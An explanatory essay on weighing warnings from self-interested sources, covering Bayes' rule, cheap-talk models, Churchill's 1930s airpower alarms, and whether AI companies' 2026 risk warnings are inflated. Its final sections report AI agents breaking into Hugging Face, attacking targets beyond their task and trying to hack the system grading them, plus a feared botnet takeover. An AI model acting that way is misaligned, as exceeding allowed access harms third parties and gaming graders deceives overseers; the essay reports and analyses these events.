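### What a warning is worth

A listener can avoid both mistakes by using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Suppose the minister thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the neighbour is preparing to mine the harbour. A careful officer warns in 90 percent of the cases where the danger is real and in 30 percent of the cases where it isn't. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and the officer warns in 90 of them. The officer also warns in 270 of the other 900. Since 90 of the 360 warnings are right, a warning should raise the minister's estimate from 10 to 25 percent.

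Suppose that 100 of 1,000 possible threats are real, and that an alarmist officer warns of 95 percent of the real ones and 90 percent of the others. The officer gives 905 warnings, of which 95 are right, so a warning raises the minister's estimate that a threat is real only from 10 percent to about 10.5 percent. Like a panel chosen for its pessimism, the officer misses few dangers, but the minister learns almost nothing from a warning.

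| Officer | Warns when the danger is real | Warns when there is none | Chance of mining after a warning | Chance of mining after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90 percent | 30 percent | 25 percent | 1.6 percent |
| Alarmist | 95 percent | 90 percent | 10.5 percent | 5.3 percent |
| Reluctant | 50 percent | 5 percent | 53 percent | 5.5 percent |

The strength of a warning as evidence depends only on the ratio between how often the officer warns when the danger is real and how often when it isn't. The careful officer is three times as likely to warn when the danger is real, so a warning triples the odds of mining, from 1:9 to 3:9. The reluctant officer's warning multiplies the odds by ten. That officer misses half the real dangers, but the minister should take notice of any warning the officer does give.

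The source's motive doesn't affect this calculation. The result is 10.5 percent whether the alarmist wants a bigger budget or fears an inquiry, so a frightened source can be as uninformative as a greedy one. If the minister ignores the warning completely, the estimate only falls back to the original 10 percent. A warning would be a sign of safety only if the source warned more often when there was no danger than when there was, and hardly anyone does that.

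A source's motive is useful to the minister when the source has no track record, or has one only on a different subject. The planner has reason to exaggerate the threat from mines but not from storms, so the minister would discount only the planner's warnings about mines. The watch officer has reason to exaggerate both threats, so the minister would discount all of the watch officer's warnings.

### How much can a biased expert say?

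So far the officers have warned at fixed rates, but an adviser who knows the minister discounts warnings may exaggerate more to compensate. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can still credibly say.

Suppose the danger to the harbour lies somewhere between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely. Only the planner knows the level. The minister wants spending, measured on the same scale, to equal the danger, while the planner wants it to be 0.1 higher. Each of them loses the square of the gap between actual spending and the amount they want. Talking doesn't itself add to either one's loss, nobody can check what the planner says, and both know about the planner's bias.

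The planner can't credibly report the exact level. If the minister believed every number, a planner who saw 0.4 would say 0.5. If the minister started subtracting 0.1, the same planner would say 0.6. No fixed correction works, because the planner can always add it back.

A vaguer message can be credible, though. Suppose the planner says only whether the danger is below or above 0.3. The minister then spends the middle of the range reported, which is 0.15 for "below" and 0.65 for "above". A planner who sees a danger of 0.25 wants spending of 0.35, which is closer to 0.15, and so truthfully says "below". A planner who sees a danger of 0.35 wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.65, and so truthfully says "above". Neither would gain by lying, so the minister can believe either message.

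The cutoff comes from the planner who is undecided between the two messages. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes for a course at MIT, sets out the condition. For a bias b and a cutoff c, the spending that the undecided planner wants, c + b, must lie halfway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2. This gives:

c = 1/2 − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the cutoff is 0.3. At a bias of 0.25, the cutoff reaches zero, so no values lie below it, and at that bias or higher the planner can say nothing credible. Three separate messages are possible only if the bias is less than 1/12, according to the thresholds in *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025).

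| Planner's bias | Most the planner can credibly say | Minister's average squared error, compared with no advice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Below 0.13, between 0.13 and 0.47, or above 0.47 | 19 percent |
| 0.1 | Below 0.3 or above 0.3 | 37 percent |
| 0.2 | Below 0.1 or above 0.1 | 73 percent |
| 0.25 or more | Nothing | 100 percent |

With a bias of 0.1, one crude message still removes almost two-thirds of the minister's error. The reassuring message is more precise than the alarming one, because "below 0.3" covers less than half as much of the scale as "above 0.3". The vagueness hurts the planner too. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026), which builds on the same model, shows that both sides prefer the version with more messages.

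The model also has a gloomier outcome, in which the minister ignores the planner completely. The planner then has no reason to choose words carefully, so the words carry no information. *Learning from Experts* (2008) points out that a listener who expects only noise from an expert will always turn out to be right. A minister who distrusts every interested source can therefore cause the silence or nonsense that seems to justify the distrust.

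Some sources want as much spending as possible whatever the level of danger. If a shipyard is one of them, the minister can learn nothing from what it says about how great the danger is. But the shipyard might still say truthfully which of two harbours is in more danger, provided it earns the same from protecting either. Wolitzky describes an example in which a seller of two products tells a buyer which is better. The seller is equally happy to sell either, so the buyer can believe the comparison, and the chance of a sale rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Wolitzky questions how robust this is, because even a slight preference for selling one of the products could decide what the seller says.

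#### When lying has a price

Real experts may face a penalty if someone catches them lying, or may simply dislike lying. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, adds these deterrents to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that experts almost always claim more danger than they see. On average they don't deceive the listener, who expects the exaggeration and allows for it. They keep exaggerating because the listener would discount an honest warning too, and so underestimate the danger.

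Suppose every planner in the navy reports double the odds they believe, and the minister halves every report to correct for this. If a new planner honestly writes "5 percent", the minister will believe 2.5 percent. The minister can't tell this planner from the others, so the new planner's estimate is wrongly discounted too. In Kartik's model, experts who see the greatest dangers all give the same warning, because they can't exaggerate past the top of the scale. The listener therefore has most trouble telling a serious danger from an extreme one.

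These models describe a single conversation with an expert whose bias the listener knows exactly, but a real minister has to guess the bias. The models may also be too pessimistic. Kartik notes that people in experiments often convey more of the truth than the theory of free talk predicts.

### What can make a biased source more credible?

A statement against interest is a judgment that harms the position of the person who gives it. If the planner says the harbour is safe, the navy may lose its minesweepers. Suppose the planner would say this in only 1 percent of cases where the danger was real, but in 20 percent where it wasn't. Hearing it should cut the minister's estimate of the chance of danger from 10 percent to about half of one percent. Wolitzky gives the same intuition for Crawford and Sobel's model, where an expert biased towards alarm should be able to "confess" that the danger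 is at its lowest.

To do this, the minister needs to know the planner's real interest. A planner who has given up on getting minesweepers and now wants submarines may be glad to call mines a minor danger. Someone can also concede a small point to win trust on a larger one. A person who speaks against their own interest is probably sincere but may still be wrong.

Offering to give something up works in a similar way. Suppose the planner offers to give up a frigate if the minister buys the minesweepers. The minesweepers are worth 30 to a planner who believes in the mines, because they would save the harbour, and 10 to one who doesn't, because they only enlarge the fleet. If the frigate is worth 20, only the believer will make the offer. If it is worth 5, both will, and if it is worth 40, neither will. The frigate's value therefore has to fall between 10 and 30, and the navy has to bear the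 loss. The offer means little if the planner expects the next budget to replace the frigate.

Economists use the term "burned money" for a loss that a speaker accepts only to be believed. David Austen-Smith and Jeffrey Banks argued that an expert who can burn enough money can reveal exactly how great the danger is. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik found an error in their main theorem, though a corrected version keeps some of its important implications. A sacrifice also shows only what the person making it believes, and a frightened watch officer might spend a great deal on protection against a danger that doesn't exist.

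The planner's motive matters much less when the minister can check the evidence. Suppose the navy has photographs of the neighbour's docks, which it can withhold but not fake. A planner whose photographs show 50 mines being loaded will produce them. A planner whose photographs show 40 will also produce them, so that the minister doesn't assume they show fewer. The same reasoning applies to every smaller number above zero, so the minister can take a refusal to show the photographs as a sign that they show no mines.

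This reasoning fails if the minister doesn't know whether the photographs exist, or if the planner has a good reason to keep them secret, as intelligence agencies often do. It also fails if the planner can show only the alarming parts of a file, as the Bush administration did when it withheld the caveats and dissents about Iraq's weapons. The minister should therefore ask for the whole file.

Advisers with opposed interests can check each other. In one theoretical arrangement, the minister asks two advisers and threatens, if they disagree, to do something both would hate. Each then tells the truth because they expect the other to. Wolitzky calls the assumption behind this "not necessarily a realistic" one. The arrangement also depends on both advisers seeing the danger clearly, since honest people with different information will sometimes disagree.

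Lu (2017), in *Coordination-Free Equilibria in Cheap Talk Games*, allows for such errors and finds that several biased experts can't reveal the whole truth, even together. The listener does best with advisers whose biases are small as well as opposed. An army officer who wants slightly less spending on the navy would therefore be more useful than one who wants to abolish the navy.

But more advisers don't always help. If evidence is hard to produce, each adviser may leave the work to the others, and *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* shows that the listener can then be worse off than with fewer advisers. Rivals also stop checking each other when they find a shared interest, as the American armed services often did in a larger total defence budget.

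### Churchill and the German air force

In the 1930s Winston Churchill, then a member of the British Parliament without a government post, exaggerated a real danger. On 28 November 1934, according to Hansard (1934), the official record of debates, he told the House of Commons that Germany's secret air force was "rapidly approaching equality with our own". If both countries kept to their existing programmes, he said, the German force would be at least as strong as Britain's within a year, nearly 50 percent stronger by the end of 1936, and nearly twice as strong in 1937. He also expected a week or ten days of intensive bombing to kill or maim at least 30,000 to 40,000 people in London, and hoped listeners would regard every claim in the speech as an understatement.

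Churchill had sent these points to the government beforehand and invited it to correct them. Stanley Baldwin, replying as a senior minister, put German strength at between 600 and about 1,000 military aircraft of all kinds. Britain had 880 in its regular front-line units and many more outside them. Baldwin expected Britain to keep a lead in Europe of nearly 50 percent for another year if Germany did not speed up its programme.

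Baldwin was right about the current numbers. *The 'Dreadful Note of Preparation'*, a chapter of the official history of the Royal Air Force (RAF), reports that Germany had 584 operational aircraft in December 1934. But Germany adopted a larger programme in January 1935. In March, Hitler told visiting British ministers that the German air force had caught up with the RAF. Germany can't have had more than about 1,000 operational aircraft then, while the RAF had at least 3,000, including reserves. Hitler may have been lying to intimidate Britain, or may have confused Germany's total with Britain's front line.

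The British Cabinet believed Hitler over its own Air Staff, the officers who ran the RAF. The Air Staff correctly insisted that Britain was still well ahead of Germany. A larger German threat would have brought it money and aircraft, so its reassurance looks like a statement against interest. However, it also had a reason to be reassuring, because it feared that very fast growth would swamp the RAF with novices and outdated machines.

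Baldwin then made a statement against his own interest that was mistaken. On 22 May 1935 he told the Commons that his forecast for the coming year had been "completely wrong". Few admissions are more damaging to a politician, and the House took it as unusual candour. According to the official history, the confession was inaccurate and unnecessary. Baldwin's forecast had assumed that Germany would not speed up its rearmament, but it did. He had also accepted Hitler's figures and concluded that the Air Staff's must be too low.

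By then Churchill's forecasts had grown. On 2 May 1935 he predicted that Germany would be three to four times as strong as Britain by the end of the year. Even the International Churchill Society prints the speech with an editor's note describing the forecast as "unduly pessimistic in point of time".

In the Churchill Archive's *Churchill and Airpower*, the historian Richard Overy explains where the numbers came from. Malcolm Christie, a former British air attaché in Berlin, gave the Foreign Office unreliable information, and an official there passed information on to Churchill. Most of Christie's figures greatly overstated German readiness, often because they counted training aircraft as front-line ones. Overy thinks Churchill certainly seems to have believed the danger was great. The campaign gave him a way to attack the government, but it also earned him a reputation as a warmonger among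 a largely anti-war public. The harm to his reputation makes it more likely that he was sincere, but it isn't evidence that the figures were accurate.

The danger was still growing very fast. The historian Adam Tooze estimates that German industry could build no more than a hundred aircraft a year in 1932 (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2019). By September 1939 the German front line had 3,609 aircraft according to the official history, or 2,893 serviceable combat aircraft according to *German Air Strength 1933 to 1939* (Overy, 1984). Churchill's biographer Martin Gilbert had used a higher figure, at least 4,300, to defend Churchill's long-term forecasts. The two lower counts are roughly two to two and a half times the 1,476 aircraft in Britain's home front line. Churchill had expected Germany to be nearly twice as strong as Britain by 1937, two years earlier.

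A careful listener in 1934 could have applied a different discount to each part of Churchill's warning. Baldwin's reply confirmed that Germany was building an air force, so that part needed almost no discount. Churchill's claim about Germany's current strength needed a large discount, because the government's figures contradicted it and his informants were secret. His forecasts for 1936 and 1937 depended on German decisions that nobody in London could check. Those forecasts justified preparing to build aircraft faster, without assuming that Germany was already ahead.

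Someone who rejected the whole warning because Churchill wanted to embarrass the government would have missed the growth of the German air force. According to Overy, the concern about air power led Neville Chamberlain, prime minister from May 1937, to put more money into fighters and radar, which helped Britain in the Battle of Britain in 1940. But taking alarm too literally also did harm. France made what the official history calls "panic" orders between 1933 and 1935, and by 1938 had hundreds of aircraft that were unfit to fight modern German ones.

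Exaggeration also discouraged some of the people it should have prompted to act. In October 1941 Churchill complained to the head of the RAF that the Air Staff's exaggerated picture of bombing had "depressed the Statesmen responsible for pre-war policy". Churchill himself had given a similar picture in a 1934 speech, though he had rejected the most extreme claims.

### Scores for the frightened, independent sources for the greedy

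If fear of blame has made the watch officer alarmist, the minister can score the officer's forecasts. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurs, 0 if it doesn't). The score is a penalty, and on average the officer keeps it lowest by reporting the true belief. Suppose the officer thinks the chance of mining is 5 percent. Writing "5 percent" gives an average penalty of 0.0475, compared with 0.35 for "60 percent" and 0.05 for "0 percent."

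The minister can also use the scores to estimate the warning rates for Bayes' rule. If 10 percent of dangers are real, 100 scored cases will include about 90 without a real danger, which is plenty to distinguish an officer who warns in 30 percent of them from one who warns in 90 percent. The minister will learn much less about how many real dangers the officer misses, because only about 10 cases will involve one. The count of false alarms will be too high if some warnings prevented the attacks they predicted.

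Scoring works only if the officer cares more about the score than about being blamed at the next inquiry. An officer who expects to be dismissed after one missed attack will overwarn and accept a bad score. The minister would have to make the score count towards promotion and promise to protect anyone who gave honest odds before an attack.

The planner is harder to influence this way, because he may value a fleet of minesweepers more than a good forecasting record. Kartik's model suggests that the planner would exaggerate less if pay and promotion depended more on accuracy, but the minister would also need a source that has its own evidence and either no stake in the ships or an opposing one. An army officer who relies on the navy's photographs will mostly repeat the navy's mistakes. In 1935 a minister who heard alarming figures from the Foreign Office and then similar ones from Churchill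 might have thought each confirmed the other, when both had probably come from Christie.

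## Are AI companies' warnings about AI inflated by self-interest?

Self-interest probably influences the remedies AI companies propose more than it influences their belief in the danger. Some of their leaders warned about AI before they had companies to profit from, and many researchers with nothing to sell share the fear. But the companies mostly ask for rules that would cost them little, and nobody can yet check their most alarming forecasts.

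### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it might kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), 100 million people saw his posts. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

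On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive called for the industry to slow down (Amodei, 2026). His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

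Eleven days later Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, addressed the United Nations Security Council. *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Altman told the council no level of catastrophic risk from AI was acceptable. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes Amodei as saying AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it badly.

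Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) pointed out that both had also released new models in the week after they first called for a slower pace. Amodei had defined pacing as taking enough time to make models safe, and had said that it didn't mean halting work on them, so the releases were less contradictory than they seem. Still, they gave people a reason to ask what the companies were willing to give up.

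### What critics think the companies gain

In ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), Garance Burke of the Associated Press wrote that the companies stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from the share listings. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told Burke that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. On this account, the companies saw Coxon's resignation, which they had not arranged, as an opportunity to present themselves as the careful ones.

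Some critics think AI companies' warnings are a kind of advertising. The blogger Scott Alexander, who rejects the charge, summarises it in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) as the claim that AI smart enough to kill everyone must be smart enough to do a customer's office work. The charge fits some warnings better than others. Customers might well pay more for a model that is frighteningly good at finding security flaws, but a model that attacks targets nobody asked it to attack is a worse product, and Amodei's essay is mostly about that problem. Warnings might impress investors more easily than customers, since investors care about how powerful the technology will become.

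This complaint goes back at least to 2019. That February, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that wrote passable paragraphs, and held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released that version in November, and no disaster followed. *Some of All Fears* (Sharp 2026) lists GPT-2 among the past warnings of Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI. Another is his 2025 warning that AI could "soon" eliminate half of entry-level jobs and push unemployment to 20 percent. US unemployment is nowhere near that, but a warning that something "could soon" happen is too vague to be judged right or wrong.

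GPT-2 looks like a false alarm, but it did little harm, since the public only waited nine months for a text generator. OpenAI was still a nonprofit when it announced GPT-2, although it set up a profit-making arm the following month. Sharp thinks AI leaders are sincere zealots living in an echo chamber, which would make their warnings honest errors rather than lies told for money.

According to Alexander, the most popular charge is regulatory capture, where an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. If AI is too dangerous for most companies to build, a few large ones may end up with the whole market. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, Noah (2026) wants regulation but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Reason's *The 'AI safety' movement is making AI less safe* (2026) similarly complains that fear of superintelligence is already concentrating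 AI in fewer hands and making it less transparent. That would be bad even if everyone who spread the fear meant well.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of extinction distracts from existing harms. Her main example was military AI, which people already use to kill. Albergotti (2026), in *We have nothing to fear but AI fear itself*, similarly worries that people will overlook economic and social upheaval. This charge is only partly fair to Amodei, who has warned loudly about job losses and built much of his September essay around a hacking incident that had just happened. But he lists loss of control, cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks in that essay, and leaves out the strain that data centres put on the environment, which Burke names as a subject the companies would find less comfortable.

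David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, dismisses calls for a slowdown as fearmongering from the "Doomer Industrial Complex". The phrase, adapted from President Eisenhower's warning about a "military-industrial complex", suggests that the people who raise the alarm make their living by doing so.

### Would the proposed rules cost the companies anything?

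Amodei proposed three steps in September. Each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step at once, whatever its rivals did.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks all these proposals benefit Anthropic. The company already does much of the testing it wants the government to require of everyone. Karpf also doubts that the evaluators would stay independent. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so an evaluator who works in its offices for a fifth of that pay will eventually apply for one. Banks accept resident supervisors because the government forces them to, and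 Karpf thinks evaluators without government backing would resemble the accountants who approved Enron's books.

Whether a speed limit would hurt the leading company depends on its design. Suppose Anthropic's best model scores 100 on some scale and a rival's scores 90. If the law lets every company improve by at most 5 points a month, the rival stays 10 points behind. If it instead bans any model above 105 until the maker has proved its safeguards, the rival can catch up while Anthropic waits. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would give developers more time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". By that description, a company that calls for such a slowdown is not arguing against its own commercial interest.

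Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, according to Karpf. They would have had little reason to do so if the plan mainly helped Anthropic compete with their own companies. But the largest companies may share an interest in rules that smaller ones can't afford to follow.

A draft federal bill shows more clearly what Anthropic was asking for. The company had given it to a few congressional offices, and the press obtained it in October. According to Politico's summary, quoted in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026), the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that had escaped its developer's control.

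A bar this high would not shut many rivals out of the market, which counts against the simplest version of the capture charge. It would seldom restrain Anthropic either. Officials could not act until a disaster was imminent, while Amodei's essay argues for slowing down well before that. Merchant, who distrusts the companies, calls the bill a bad joke. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who takes the danger of extinction very seriously, also finds it unacceptable in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft put older proposals into legal language and left out much that the company wanted, partly because the ideas about pacing were so new.

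In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a stronger law that would include audits, resident evaluators and speed limits to stop AI from taking over its own development completely. These limits could be expensive for a leading company, depending on the details. Amodei published the outline after critics had attacked the draft bill, so it may reflect a change of mind, a response to pressure, or the time it takes to write policy.

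### Are experts outside the companies as worried?

Alexander gives three replies to the charge that the warnings are a corporate plot. He first argues that AI experts without ties to the big companies are just as concerned as those inside them. His main evidence is a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and 72 percent wanted AI safety research to get higher priority.

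The question covers more than extinction, since people could permanently lose control of their future and still be alive. Results also vary between editions of the survey. In 2023 the median answer to the same question was 5 percent and the average was 16.2 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The average was higher because a minority gave very high numbers.

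AI Impacts, which runs the survey, got 2,778 responses from 18,459 working email addresses in 2023, or 15 percent. If worried researchers are more likely to reply, the results will exaggerate how common worry is. For example, if half of those who answer are worried, and worried researchers are twice as likely to answer as others, the true share of worried researchers is a third. If they are three times as likely to answer, it is a quarter. A much larger distortion seems unlikely, because the survey's title mentions progress in AI but not danger. Even a quarter of the field would be too many people to dismiss as promoting AI companies.

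A more serious weakness is that the survey's respondents may lack expertise in AI risk. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, knew little about the basic ideas of AI safety. The survey's percentages may be impressions more than considered forecasts, and could as easily be too low as too high.

The survey also can't fully support the words "just as concerned", because that would require researchers inside and outside the companies to have answered the same question. Sharp reports that an alignment lead at Anthropic puts the chance of extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. The survey wording that Alexander quotes sets no date, so a professor could give the same number while thinking of the next century. This difference matters because threat inflation includes making a danger look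 more urgent than it is. Independent researchers clearly agree that the danger is possible, but it is less clear how many think it is close.

Some researchers outside the major AI companies also warn about AI. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, told the UN Security Council that the dangers were "real and imminent". Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the award, puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity at between 10 and 50 percent. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, but he also reports that Hinton worked at Google until 2023 and left to speak about the danger. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey would slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems.

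Academics have interests too, and those who study AI safety would gain from extra funding for it. But most AI researchers work on making AI more capable, and a slowdown would hurt their field. When they support a slowdown, they are therefore going against their own interests more than Amodei is when he does.

#### What resignations show

People who quit to warn about AI give something up. Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which Alexander says could have cost him 2 million dollars. Like the planner's offer to give up a frigate, such a sacrifice is convincing only if someone who didn't believe the warning wouldn't make it. Both men gained an audience, as Coxon's post drew more than 115 million views and Kokotajlo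 went on to start a nonprofit that warns about AI, but few people would give up so much money for that.

Coxon still owns shares in OpenAI, where he worked before. An industry-wide slowdown would probably reduce their value, which adds a little to his credibility. He also told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, which someone trying to make the story as frightening as possible would have left out.

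These departures show what the people who left believed, though their sacrifice doesn't make their forecasts more accurate. We also can't tell from the departures how common the belief is, because thousands of employees stayed. Some of them may be less worried, others may think they can do more good from inside, and others may want to keep their shares.

### Did the leaders believe it before they had companies?

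Alexander's second reply is that the heads of AI companies feared AI long before they could profit from saying so. There is good evidence for this in Amodei's case. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed, he took part in a 62-page debate about the AI safety movement's strategy. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer that he worked mainly on safety and hoped to get competing organisations to cooperate.

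That same year, he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Hedley suggested that AI companies form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley told the New Yorker that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win. Fear and ambition have been in tension for almost as long as the industry has existed, and people in the same company weighed them differently.

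Karpf accepts that Amodei believes his warnings but writes that the same can't be said of Altman or Musk. However, in a February 2015 blog post, ten months before OpenAI was founded, Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, which is early evidence that he believed his warnings too.

A founder who believed AI was dangerous before starting a company probably didn't invent the danger to sell a product. But the early belief doesn't show that the founder was right, or explain how the belief became connected to the business. Suppose that in 2013 a thousand people thought AI might destroy humanity, and 990 of them concluded that nobody should build it, while 10 concluded that careful people should build it first. Only the 10 would go on to found AI companies. Years later, every founder would have a record of early concern and would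 also believe that the world is safer with their own company in the lead.

In his account of Anthropic's founding, Amodei writes that the size of the risk from AI depends on the choices of the people who build it, so a careful company could make the whole industry less dangerous by setting an example. He admits that the example works best if the company is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. On this account, the fear is sincere but leads to the same action as greed would, which is to build advanced AI and try to stay ahead.

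Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes this objection to Alexander in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander opposes a general rule that people who think their employer is recklessly building a dangerous technology should quit and tell the world, because he wants to keep open a plan in which the more responsible companies race ahead and then use their lead to work on safety. Buterin replies that this plan is essentially the same as the openly nationalistic case for speed, since in both the good side hurries to build powerful AI before the bad side can.

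The second reply also defends the proposed remedy less well than it defends the warnings of danger. Amodei wanted companies to cooperate as early as 2017, but he writes that slowing AI down made little sense in 2023, because models were then too primitive to teach researchers much about safety. He began to argue for a slowdown in 2026, when, as Karpf points out, Anthropic was winning the race. Amodei says the technology changed, and the break-in at Hugging Face is a real reason to reconsider. But Anthropic's competitive position changed over the same period, so we can't tell from the timing which change mattered more.

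### Would it make sense as a plot?

Alexander's third reply is that these plots, if real, would be "incredibly dumb". Events in Washington partly support him. Curi (2026) reports in *Washington's message to AI execs* that lawmakers and White House officials have come to see AI leaders as a huge political liability. President Trump called the talk of risks to humanity a hoax. He also told the United Nations that the United States rejected global regulation of AI, the day before Amodei and Altman spoke there. A company that wanted friendly rules from this government would have done better to praise its policies. A marketing department also would not have had the head of alignment research agree in public that the company had no plan.

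The warnings had some effect. Amodei notes in his November essay that a White House accord on superintelligence has since recommended measures similar to his resident evaluators.

The reply also answers only the crudest version of the charge. Like the defence lobby that Les Aspin described, an AI company could exaggerate a danger without anyone plotting to do so. A sincere researcher might write an alarming paper, a press officer might choose which part to publicise, and a lobbyist might leave the most expensive remedy out of a draft bill. None of them has to lie or know the whole result. Burke's account of how the companies used Coxon's resignation is a charge of this kind, and arguing that a grand conspiracy would be stupid doesn't refute it.

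### The people who say there is no danger

Many of those who dismiss the danger also have money at stake. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, says he isn't worried, and Alexander points out that he runs an AI company worth 3 billion dollars. Sacks is a venture capitalist in San Francisco. Trump has made deals with technology companies that tie the economy more closely to their success, and AI has driven much of the recent growth in the American economy. All three would lose something if a frightened public demanded a halt, so each has a motive to play down the threat.

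LeCun should face the same tests as Amodei. He dismissed fears of AI taking over for years before he started his company, so he didn't adopt the view to protect it. But he spent those years at Meta, which also builds AI, and a selection effect may apply to him too, since people who expect AI to be harmless have the least reason to avoid building it. A listener who discounts Amodei's alarm because of Anthropic's share sale should also discount LeCun's reassurance. The listener can then rely on the surveys of researchers, who are divided but on the whole more worried than LeCun.

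Sacks's phrase describes some real incentives. Kokotajlo and Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, both left the company to found nonprofits concerned with AI risk, and such groups would find it harder to raise money if people stopped worrying. But these groups are small compared with the companies whose growth a slowdown would threaten, so if financial interests determined which views were most prominent, we would expect to hear more reassurance than alarm.

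### What has actually happened so far

It was easier in 2019 than it is now to accuse AI companies of inventing dangers. The break-in at Hugging Face had a victim outside OpenAI, and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated it. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the good of the group, and tried to hack the system grading them. The Associated Press reports that AI agents have also behaved unexpectedly on American government websites. Incidents like these make poor publicity because they embarrassed the companies and brought demands for tighter control.

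They prove something narrower than what the companies warn of. Amodei and Sharp mostly agree about what happened in July but disagree about what it implies. Amodei concedes that the break-in hurt nobody and did very little economic damage, but he fears a future swarm that behaves just as badly and is much more capable. Sharp thinks the behaviour did not arise spontaneously, that safety organisations described it too dramatically, and that Amodei and others assume people will be helpless to respond. He points out, for example, that most large companies keep backups disconnected from any network.

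Amodei also stood to gain from the example, since the year's worst incident was his main competitor's. But he wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic and that every company should act as though the break-in had been its own.

Amodei's botnet forecast is a worst-case estimate of what a swarm could be capable of within 6 to 12 months. It gives no probability, so a reader can't tell whether he thinks the chance is 2 percent or 50. The minister would find the same fault in a memo about mines.

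The industry's record on other forecasts suggests discounting its warnings modestly. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that almost everyone had expected too little, including AI researchers and forecasters with excellent records on world politics. Company leaders were the main exception, and were only slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that events they expected in six months took between six and 18 months. If we stretch Amodei's forecast in the same way, the dangerous swarm becomes possible between March 2027 and September 2029.

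This correction comes from forecasts of AI's capabilities. Harm is harder to predict because it also depends on what defenders do in the meantime. Todd had been accused of repeating the companies' hype in an earlier article, so his conclusion helps his own defense, but he also judged his own forecasts too slow. At the least, his scores make it hard to argue that company leaders routinely invent capabilities for their technology.

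### Fear of blame

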